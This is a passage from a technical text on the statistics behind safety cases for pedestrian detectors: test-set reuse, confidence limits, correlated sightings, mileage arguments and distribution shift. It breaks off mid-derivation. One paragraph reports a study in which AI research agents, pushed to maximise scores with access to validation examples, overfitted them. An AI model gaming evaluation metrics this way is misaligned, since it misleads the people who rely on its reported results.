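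With a complete log, an assessor can check that the team kept to its plan, and can make an allowance for the number of attempts. If the team fixed its *k* candidates before seeing any validation scores, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of them satisfies

$$R(f) \le R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the earlier test-set bound with *k* in place of 1 and the validation set as *S*. For 2,000 independent sightings and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin rises from 2.7 percentage points for one candidate to 4.2 for fifty and 5.1 for the 2,000 checkpoints. Counting the candidates tried is not enough for Bayesian optimisation, because earlier scores determine which candidates the team tries next.

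In AMLAS, this log is the evidence for claim G4.6. It can prove that the search was disciplined and how many attempts the team recorded, but not that the chosen detector is safe. It also cannot rule out unrecorded attempts. An assessor can look for these by comparing the log with the computing bills. If the log lists 50 runs and the bills cover 400, the team must explain the difference.

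## Reusing the final test set

When a model fails its final test, the team will usually change it and ask for another test. Suppose the invented detector, with its 132 misses in 2,000 sightings, failed under the confidence-interval rule. The person who keeps the test data mentions that a third of the misses came at night. The developers record more night drives, retrain the detector and submit it for another test. New test data would take more driving and labelling, so everyone would like to reuse the old 2,000 sightings.

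The new detector was not trained on those images, but it was built only because the old detector failed on them. If the night scenes in the test set had been slightly easier, the old detector might have passed and nobody would have retrained it. The new detector's score on the same test set therefore does not meet the independence condition.

### What scores give away

An artificial example shows how much information can leak through scores alone. A test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 random rules for guessing them. Each rule scores close to 50%. The developer reverses the rules that scored below 50%, then answers each question by a majority vote of all 100. The vote will be right on about 57% of the test questions but only 50% of new ones. With 1,000 rules, it would reach about 71% on the test and still 50%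 on new questions.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, note that this kind of strategy resembles the common practice of combining selected models. With *k* models and *n* test cases, it can bias the score by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas the error for models chosen without looking at the test results is only of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

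A developer who keeps the changes that raised a pedestrian detector's test score and drops the ones that lowered it is doing a milder version of building the detector from random guesses, because luck decided some of the results.

### How many cases repeated tests need

Suppose first that a team fixes *T* models before any of them meets the test set. It wants every test error to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true error, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, give the number of independent cases that is enough:

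$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

This is the bound for *k* candidates from the tuning log, solved for *n* and extended to cover errors in both directions. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 (one percentage point) and $\delta$ = 0.05, testing one model takes about 18,400 cases, and testing 100 models on the same set takes about 41,500. A fresh set for each of the 100 would take about 4.1 million cases in total, so reuse saves a lot of labelling.

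The formula adds up the chance of a misleading score for each of the *T* models. Once developers react to results, the sum must also include the models they might have built if the results had been different. Hubis and colleagues count these possible models as the branches of a tree. If every test reports pass or fail and the team carries on either way, the second model could be either of two, the third any of four, and so on, so ten tests involve 1,023 possible models. Replacing *T* with that number restores the guarantee, provided the developers learn nothing else about the test data.

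The same count for other kinds of feedback gives these figures for ten tests, again with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.05:

| What the developers learn after each test | Independent cases that are enough |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, and testing ends at the first pass | 30,000 |
| Pass or fail, and testing continues either way | 53,000 |
| Which of eight conditions went worst | 113,000 |
| The exact number of misses | 620,000 |
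| Anything at all, with a fresh set each time | 300,000 in total |

The top row is the useful one for a safety test. If testing ends at the first pass, there is a second model only if the first fails, and a third only if the first two fail. The tree then has only one path, so the developers' plans can be treated as fixed in advance, and the original formula holds with *T* = 10.

In that case, extra attempts lower the number of misses allowed only slightly. With 2,000 independent sightings and a single attempt, the hypothetical team could allow about 120 misses and have 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 7%. To allow five attempts with the same overall risk, it needs 99% confidence on each, which lowers the limit to about 113 misses. For ten attempts, the limit is about 110.

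Exact scores require far more data. By this count, they need more than ten fresh test sets would, which makes reuse pointless. But the count is a worst case, and adding noise to the scores can reduce the amount of data needed.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to answer many questions about a hidden test set while giving little away. Their procedure, Thresholdout, sits between the developers and the hidden data. For each model it does the following:

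1. It computes the model's score on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, it returns the training score. Random noise blurs the threshold slightly. The developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If the scores differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
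4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single image from having much influence on the answer, so developers can't tune a model to individual images. This property, called differential privacy, came from work on protecting people's records in databases. The budget falls only when a question exposes overfitting, so a team could ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them did.

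A pedestrian detector would use up the budget quickly, because a gap as large as detector A's five points would use one unit every time. The proof by Dwork and colleagues allows any other data set in place of the training set, so the team could compare the hidden score with the validation score instead. It would then use budget only when tuning had made the validation score misleading.

The size of the test set is a harder problem. If the team wants ten answers accurate to one percentage point, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the theorem require about 100 million cases. These constants are probably very loose, but a team with 2,000 sightings can't quote the guarantee in a safety case. For a handful of tests, reporting only pass or fail is simpler and needs far less data.

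### Why public benchmarks lasted

The best-known image benchmarks still seem informative after years of reuse, which suggests that the worst case is not typical. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50,000 test images and hundreds of published results. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy on the new sets fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, but the models ranked in much the same order.

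Reuse probably explains little of the fall in accuracy. Mania and colleagues note that models that were newer and better on the old test set also did better on the new one. If reuse had caused much of the fall, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had more time to adapt to the old test sets. The more likely cause is that the new images differed slightly from the old ones.

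Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see a public score during the contest, and a separate test set decides the final ranking. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Several explanations fit this record, and they may all be partly right. One is that models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A near-copy of an earlier model is therefore unlikely to score much better by chance. Correlated errors reduced selection bias in the fifty-setting example for the same reason.

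Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when there are more classes. If a two-class answer is wrong, the other answer must be right, but with 1,000 classes a low score reveals much less. In their worst-case analysis, the number of queries needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best deliberate attack on ImageNet raised the score by only about three percentage points with 5,000 queries.

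Another explanation comes from Blum and Hardt, whose 2015 leaderboard, the Ladder, updates a score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. If researchers already ignore small changes, they behave as if they were using the Ladder, and much of the information in the scores doesn't influence their models.

#### Newer evidence

Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI agents that carry out machine-learning research. On eight data sets, agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and hidden scores was at most 1.9 percentage points. In most cases, a new agent could also match a winning model from a description of 32 tokens (about two dozen words), which leaves little room for details specific to one test set.

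The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. Access to individual examples and pressure to pass together removed the protection that coarse feedback had given.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing an evaluation set can cause false acceptances even when its examples are hidden. A language model proposed changes to a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, all evaluated on the same set of 2,000 or 10,000 cases. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. The paper's own method reports only which change it accepts, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. Every change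 it accepted was a real improvement, and its final classifiers were within 0.04 percentage points of the best from other methods.

The findings are less reassuring when a test set reports several scores than when it reports one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that when users can weight the criteria as they like, the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling of the order of $\sqrt{k}$ for *k* models. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the attack received results for each criterion, it produced a model that ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when it received only new best overall scores.

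These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But a detector report that lists miss rates by day, night, rain and occlusion gives this richer kind of feedback.

### Rare and dangerous errors

The benchmark record is good evidence that reusing a large test set a few times won't make its overall score unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence about the errors that matter most to a safety case.

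Most of the reassuring evidence about test-set reuse concerns model rankings and average accuracy. The ranking can stay the same even when every score is too optimistic, as in the Delft study of test-set tuning.

Reusing the test set can distort results more for small groups. Suppose the 2,000 sightings include 40 of children at night, and the detector misses six of them, or 15%. The developers learn that three of the six wore dark coats beside parked cars. They add similar images to the training set, and the new detector finds those three. The group's measured miss rate falls to 7.5%, but the detector may be no better with other children at night. The overall miss rate falls by only 0.15 percentage points, so nobody watching only that figure would notice the problem.

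Pedestrian detection is also close to a two-class problem, the kind most exposed to test-set reuse. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating *n* as the number of cases that are hard to classify, since any decent model gets the rest right. If only 200 of the 2,000 sightings are hard, nearly all the misses come from those 200, and feedback can distort the score on them as easily as on a test with 200 cases.

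A vehicle team might run five final tests, whereas a benchmark has thousands of evaluations, so the number of tests is a small problem for the team. The detail in the failure reports is a much larger problem.

### Rules for testing again

Before the first test, the team should set a limit on the number of attempts and write down what the developers will learn from each. A bare "fail" reveals the least about the final test set. If the developers need a hint, the keeper can name one condition from a list fixed in advance, but the team must then account for every condition the keeper could have named. The developers can look for examples of that condition in their internal test data, or collect new ones, without opening the final test set.

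If the detector misses a wheelchair user in full daylight, engineers need to study the images, even though the team should then retire the whole test set. Removing only the drives with failures would leave drives that the old detector handled well, so the next score would be too good.

A team that expects to investigate failures can plan for it by dividing its hidden drives into blocks at random. Suppose it has 6,000 independent sightings and wants up to three attempts with an overall risk of 5%:

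| Plan | Margin on each test | What developers may study after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One set of 6,000, pass or fail only | 1.8 points | Nothing |
| Three blocks of 2,000, one per attempt | 3.2 points | The whole of the used block |

The margins come from the test-set bound, with the risk split three ways. The single set is better for a team that can find faults in its own data, while the blocks suit a team whose failures are hard to reproduce.

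The team should retire a test set when its budget runs out, or as soon as a developer sees one of its images or the result for a single image. Hubis and colleagues built the budget and the replacement into their system, ease.ml/meter. Developers state at the start how many models they will submit, and the system encrypts the test data so that only the labellers can read it. After the last submission, the system prompts for a new test set and can release the old one to the developers.

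Retired failures belong in a regression set, a collection of known hard cases that the team runs on every new version. This set helps catch old faults that return, but the team can't use it to estimate the miss rate. Suppose the team puts the 132 missed sightings in it and trains another detector that is no better overall but shares only half of the old one's misses. The new detector will find 66 of the 132, which looks like an improvement, but it will also miss 66 other sightings that the old one caught. The regression set must stay separate from the final test set, because developers will study it and tune their models to it.

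Finally, the keeper should log every access with the date, the model version, the result, and who learned it. An access is any event that releases information from the test set, including a run that crashed after printing half its results or a passing remark that "night is still bad". A tester joining the development team also counts, because they bring what they remember with them. Accesses are counted per test set, so runs by a supplier or an earlier project also use up the budget.

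Software updates also need an entry, because testing then continues after a pass. By the count that Sun and colleagues use, a tenth test has 36 possible histories if two of the previous nine were passes, but only one if all nine were failures. The allowance for the update has to cover all 36, even if the developers remember only the last result.

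## How much a test result proves

Suppose the invented team has kept to these rules, and its detector misses 120 of 2,000 sightings in a single final test on fresh data. This 6% miss rate is one percentage point below the 7% limit, but a detector with a true miss rate slightly above 7% could also score 6% by luck.

### From a score to an upper limit

An upper confidence limit allows for that luck. For a large test, the usual approximation is

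$$\hat p + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured miss rate, *n* is the number of independent sightings, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit. The limit is one-sided because only an underestimate of the miss rate is dangerous. Here it comes to 6% + 1.645 × 0.53%, or about 6.9%, so the detector passes.

The 95% means that, over many such tests, the limit would fall below the true miss rate only about 5% of the time. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 7% would miss 120 sightings or fewer in about 4% of tests. The 95% is not the probability that this detector is good enough, which depends partly on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

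### Ten sightings of each person

The formula assumes that the 2,000 sightings are independent. Suppose they come from only 200 pedestrians, each of whom appears in ten similar images.

Let *m* be the number of sightings per person and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them. If the detector's result on one sighting has variance $\sigma^2$, its total misses for one person have variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\,\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

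If the sightings were independent, the variance would be $m\sigma^2$. Correlation multiplies this by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. With ten sightings each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing 2,000 by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of about 364. Using that in the formula for the limit gives about 8%, so the detector no longer passes, even though its score is unchanged.

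| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,053 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 364 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 8.8% |

A correlation of 0.5 means that if the detector misses someone in one image, it has a 53% chance of missing them in any other. A correlation that high is plausible for a person in dark clothes on a dark street, but even 0.1 is enough to fail this detector.

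Filming the same people for longer hardly helps. With 100 sightings of each pedestrian, the team would have 20,000 sightings but an effective sample of only 396. To bring the limit down to 7% at the same 6% score, the team would need an effective sample of about 1,530, or about 840 pedestrians with ten sightings each.

### Resampling whole drives

In real data some pedestrians appear in three images and others in three hundred, and the correlation is unknown. The practical method is to resample the test set in blocks and see how much the score moves:

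1. Keep all the sightings from one drive together as a block.
2. Draw drives at random until there are as many as in the original test set. The same drive can come up more than once, and some drives will not come up at all.
3. Pool the sightings from the chosen drives and calculate the miss rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The value that 95% of the results fall below is the upper limit.

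The block can also be a single pedestrian. This is enough if sightings are linked only by being of the same person, but low sun or a dirty lens affects the sightings of every pedestrian on the same drive. Resampling by drive accounts for both kinds of link, so it is the safer default. If several drives cover the same street on the same evening, they should probably form one block.

Resampling needs a reasonable number of blocks. With only ten or twenty drives, the upper limit tends to come out too low, because so few drives give a poor estimate of how much drives vary. The method also fails when the detector misses nobody, because every resampled test then has a miss rate of zero, which makes the upper limit zero too.

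### Results for smaller groups

A detector can score well overall and still often miss one group of people. Suppose the 2,000 sightings include these groups, which may overlap. The table treats sightings as independent to keep the arithmetic simple. Its limits come from the exact binomial calculation, which is more reliable for small samples.

| Group | Sightings | Missed | Miss rate | Upper limit |
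|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 300 | 27 | 9% | 12.2% |
| Partly hidden | 200 | 36 | 18% | 23.1% |
| Children | 60 | 3 | 5% | 12.4% |

Children have the best miss rate in the table, but the result is still consistent with a true rate of 12%. If the requirement applies to children separately, the team has not met it, and has not shown that the detector breaches it either. A group with fewer than 42 independent sightings can't pass a 7% limit even if the detector misses none of them. For a group with a true miss rate of 5%, the team needs about 900 independent sightings to have an 80% chance of passing. It should therefore choose the important groups before collecting the test data and look for enough people in each.

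Testing many groups also creates more chances for error. If a team calculates separate 95% limits for 20 groups and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one limit is too low is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Whether the team needs to correct for testing 20 groups depends on what it claims. It needs no correction if it claims only that every group meets the 7% limit, and all 20 must pass for the claim to stand. The team would then make a false claim only if a group that breaches the limit passed by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, a good detector may fail because of one unlucky group. The team does need a correction if it quotes all the limits as jointly reliable, or if it looks at the results and then restricts the car to the conditions that passed.

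The simplest correction is to divide the permitted risk among the groups. With 20 groups and a total risk of 5%, each limit may be wrong with probability 0.25%, which raises the upper limit for night from 12.2% to 14.6%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) sorts the test cases into bins, calculates a binomial confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin, and splits the risk in this way so that all the intervals hold at once.

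Some recent work bounds the size of perception errors as well as their frequency. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which ranks the errors on held-out cases. With 99 comparable cases, the next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the fifth largest. The paper sets a separate bound for each region of the system's possible states, then adds up the risks to get one guarantee for a whole trajectory. This gives tighter results than applying the worst region's bound everywhere, but each region needs its own data. If 20 regions shared a 5% risk equally, each would need at least 399 cases before the ranking could give any bound. The guarantee assumes that the new case is comparable with the old ones.

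### Label errors and repeated training

A confidence limit allows for the choice of test cases, but not for mistakes in their labels. Suppose the annotators overlooked 20 pedestrians, so the test images really contain 2,020 sightings. People tend to overlook the same dim or half-hidden figures that detectors miss. If the detector missed 15 of the 20, its miss rate is 135 in 2,020, or 6.7%, and the upper limit rises from 6.9% to about 7.6% even if all the sightings are independent. Labelling mistakes can also make the detector look worse than it is, such as when an annotator marks a mannequin as a pedestrian.

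A larger test set labelled the same way would contain the same share of mistakes, so the team needs a different check. It can ask other people to label a random sample of the test drives without seeing the original labels or the detector's output, then use the disagreements to estimate how far the score could be off. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, want verification results to state their limitations and assumptions clearly, and the estimated label error is one of those limitations.

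The random seed used in training is another source of variation. This doesn't affect the test result if the car will use exactly the weights that the team tested. It matters if someone retrains the detector after the test, perhaps to include the test drives in the training data. Suppose five seeds give validation miss rates of 5.4%, 5.7%, 6.0%, 6.3% and 6.6%. The mean is 6.0% and the standard deviation 0.47 points. If the rates are roughly normal, a one-sided 95% limit for a sixth detector on the same data is

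$$6.0\% + 2.13 \times 0.47\% \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 7.1\%$$

where 2.13 replaces 1.645 because five runs give only a rough idea of the spread. This is before any allowance for the choice of test cases. A retrained detector therefore needs its own final test.

### When the test finds no failures

Some failures are so dangerous that a limit of 7% is too high. A team might want to show that the detector overlooks fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians for the whole time from when they come into view until the car has passed. A test may well find no such failure, which is encouraging but does not prove the rate is zero.

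If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. A case here is one pedestrian's whole appearance, so it needs 30,000 different encounters, and 30,000 frames would fall far short. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000, and with two failures to about 63,000.

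A detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it would get through 30,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

The rule applies when a team picks a threshold to eliminate misses. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) treats pedestrians in the foreground as safety-critical and looks for the detection threshold that misses the fewest of them. If the detector misses none of 1,000 independent foreground pedestrians in a validation set, its true miss rate could still be 0.3%, or somewhat higher because the team chose the threshold on the same data.

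CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the robotaxi company Waymo as saying that typical drivers would have had roughly 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over its mileage in Atlanta, while its own cars had none. Waymo had driven about 5.4 million miles there without a human driver by March 2026. But a driver as dangerous as the human benchmark would have a 30% chance of no such crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, the data are compatible with up to three expected crashes, or 2.5 times the benchmark rate. The Atlanta record alone therefore can't show that the cars are safer than people in this respect.

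### How many miles would be enough?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same formula to whole vehicles by treating each mile as a case. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

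That is the most favourable case, since it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its own rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it was better than human drivers if it really was 20% better.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
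| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone, and that even these figures are optimistic. The calculation treats the human rate as known, although people underreport injuries and crashes and the rate changes over time. A colleague on a safety mailing list took the RAND graph to mean that about a million miles would be enough to assess the crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

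The safer human drivers are, the farther an automated fleet must drive to show that it is at least as safe. For fatal crashes, Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, puts the distance needed "in the millions" of miles for fleets in the United States and China, but at 1.9 billion miles for Sweden, where fatal crashes are already rare.

Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected to the small fleet Kalra and Paddock assumed. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in about 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting a vehicle onto the roads in large numbers. A large fleet can show afterwards that it was safe, but by then the public has borne the risk. Strigini's answer seems right for a release decision, while Jones's point is a good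 argument for collecting data after release.

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is almost the 275 million miles in the first row of the table, but that row assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

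The evidence is much stronger for less rare crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a 95% reduction. This implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Even allowing for chance, the upper limit for the true rate is about 13% of the benchmark.

That limit assumes the company's benchmark is sound. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's warnings that its service areas have almost no snow and that the comparison doesn't allow for every difference, such as the time of day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made a separate comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. But according to Clubic, the rate in Austin was 4% higher than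 for human drivers, another case where the overall figure doesn't show a difference between groups.

### Starting from prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Nobody builds a car without other reasons to think it safe, and Strigini argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. Bayesian inference measures this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results.

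Most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same answer when a test has 120 failures, but the choice of prior matters a great deal when it has none. Few engineers could justify a complete distribution over rates as low as one in a hundred million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the method finds the most pessimistic prior compatible with them.

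In their main example, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The aim is to show that the rate is at most *p*, the human rate. After a record with no deaths, the most pessimistic prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and all the remaining probability just above *p*, because a car barely worse than the limit is the hardest bad car to detect. To reach a final confidence of *c*, the number of miles without a death is approximately

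$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

For a final confidence of 95%, this gives:

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. A sceptical assessor needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while a confident one needs far fewer. In the last row, the assessor is already as confident as the claim requires, so no driving is needed. The result is conservative about everything except $\theta$.

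Prior confidence of 90% would be hard to defend for a learned detector on its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from a simpler safety system that can stop the car and be verified by conventional means. They also assume that the risk is the same in every mile and that miles are independent. Under this method, a death during testing greatly increases the number of miles required. After one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

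Changing the software also weakens the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests supporting a reliability claim must use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues allow some credit for an older version if the assessor states how confident they are that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor's strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to the old version.

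In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) don't assume that test results are independent. They note that a sudden change in driving conditions can make a series of mistakes likely. In some of their scenarios, an assessor gains less confidence from a record without failures than from one with a few, because a few isolated failures can show that failures don't come in clusters, which a perfect record can't show. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes still conservative, so the team has to check the effect for its own case.

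The level of detail in the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study classifiers such as a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In one example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only four failures, without their types, an assessor who tried to allow for the missing detail cautiously might still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even a detailed log can have uncertain labels. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to judge whether a crash would have followed otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad don't model errors in that judgement. For the pedestrian detector, the log should at least record misses and false alarms separately and identify the drive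 and the pedestrian for each miss, because nobody can calculate the effective sample size later without those details.

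## What a test score says about other driving conditions

A confidence limit applies only to the conditions in which the test sightings were collected. If the invented team collected its 2,000 sightings in three cities during a dry summer, the 6.9% limit holds for those cities in a dry summer. Driving in a different mix of conditions is called distribution shift. What the team can still conclude then depends on whether the car meets familiar conditions in new proportions, conditions that the test sampled thinly, or conditions that are absent from the data.

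### Familiar conditions in new proportions

Suppose this time that the 120 misses consist of 64 among 1,600 sightings by day and 56 among 400 at night. The detector misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 14% at night, and a fifth of the sightings are at night, so the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 14\% = 6\%$$

A taxi fleet that works mostly in the evening might meet half its pedestrians at night. The same detector would then miss 9% of pedestrians overall, which is over the 7% limit.

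Statisticians call this calculation reweighting. If $r_g$ is the miss rate in condition *g* and $q_g$ is that condition's share of sightings in use, the overall rate in use is

$$R_{\text{use}} = \sum_g q_g\, r_g$$

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. For the taxi fleet, each night sighting counts four times as much as a daytime one, and the standard error rises from 0.52 to 0.90 percentage points. The estimated miss rate reaches 7% when 30% of sightings are at night, but under the confidence-interval rule the detector already fails when about 22% are at night.

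The formula also assumes that the team knows each condition's share in use, that the test covers every condition the car will meet, and that the miss rate within each condition is the same in use as in the test. The last assumption can easily be false. Suppose 300 of the 400 night sightings were under street lights, where the detector missed 8%, and 100 were on unlit roads, where it missed 32%. If half of the fleet's night sightings are on unlit roads, its miss rate is 20% at night and 12% overall, not 9%. Treating lit and unlit roads as separate conditions would correct this, but each split leaves fewer sightings in each group.

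Reweighting suits covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) calls a change in the labels themselves posterior drift. Reweighting the images can't correct for this drift, which could happen if annotators label a person on a scooter as a pedestrian in one city and as a vehicle in another.

Other names have less settled meanings. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines subpopulation shift as a change in how common each label is, while the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term for testing on one part of the training distribution, with attention to the part where the model performs worst. A safety case should therefore describe the change itself, such as a rise in night sightings from 20% to 50%.

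### Conditions with only a few sightings

Suppose ten of the 2,000 sightings were in heavy rain, and the detector missed one of those ten. The measured miss rate in heavy rain is 10%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is 39%. If heavy rain stays at 0.5% of sightings, this uncertainty hardly matters, because even a 39% miss rate would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. In a city where a fifth of sightings are in heavy rain, misses in the rain could add anything from almost nothing to about eight points.

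Groups with few examples also cause problems during tuning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines ways to correct models that rely on misleading cues. In all but one of its data sets, the rarest groups had only two examples each. The study selected models by their average accuracy over groups, so those two examples had a large influence. The validation scores consistently overestimated test performance and sometimes led to the wrong hyper-parameters. This happens because a poor model can do well on two examples by chance. A detector that misses half the pedestrians in some condition still has a 25% chance of finding both of two, so about a dozen of fifty such candidates would appear perfect.

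### Conditions absent from the data

Now suppose that 2% of the pedestrians the car meets will be in fog, and that the test included no fog. The other 98% resemble the test, so the detector misses 6% of them. If $r_{\text{fog}}$ is the unknown miss rate in fog, then

$$R_{\text{use}} = 0.98 \times 6\% + 0.02 \times r_{\text{fog}}$$

The miss rate in fog must be between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate is between 5.9% and 7.9%. This range is fairly narrow only because fog is rare. The test doesn't constrain the rate in fog, so the detector could miss 56% of pedestrians in fog and still meet an overall limit of 7%.

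Allowing for chance in the test widens the range. If the rate in the tested conditions is at its upper limit of 6.9%, the overall rate could be as high as 8.8%.

To learn anything about $r_{\text{fog}}$, the team needs either data from fog or an assumption that connects fog to clear weather.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such a connection requires. They consider yes-or-no classifiers, so we can think of a simplified detector that decides whether a small window of the image contains a pedestrian. The source *S* is clear weather and the target *T* is fog. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier *h* in a family *H* satisfies

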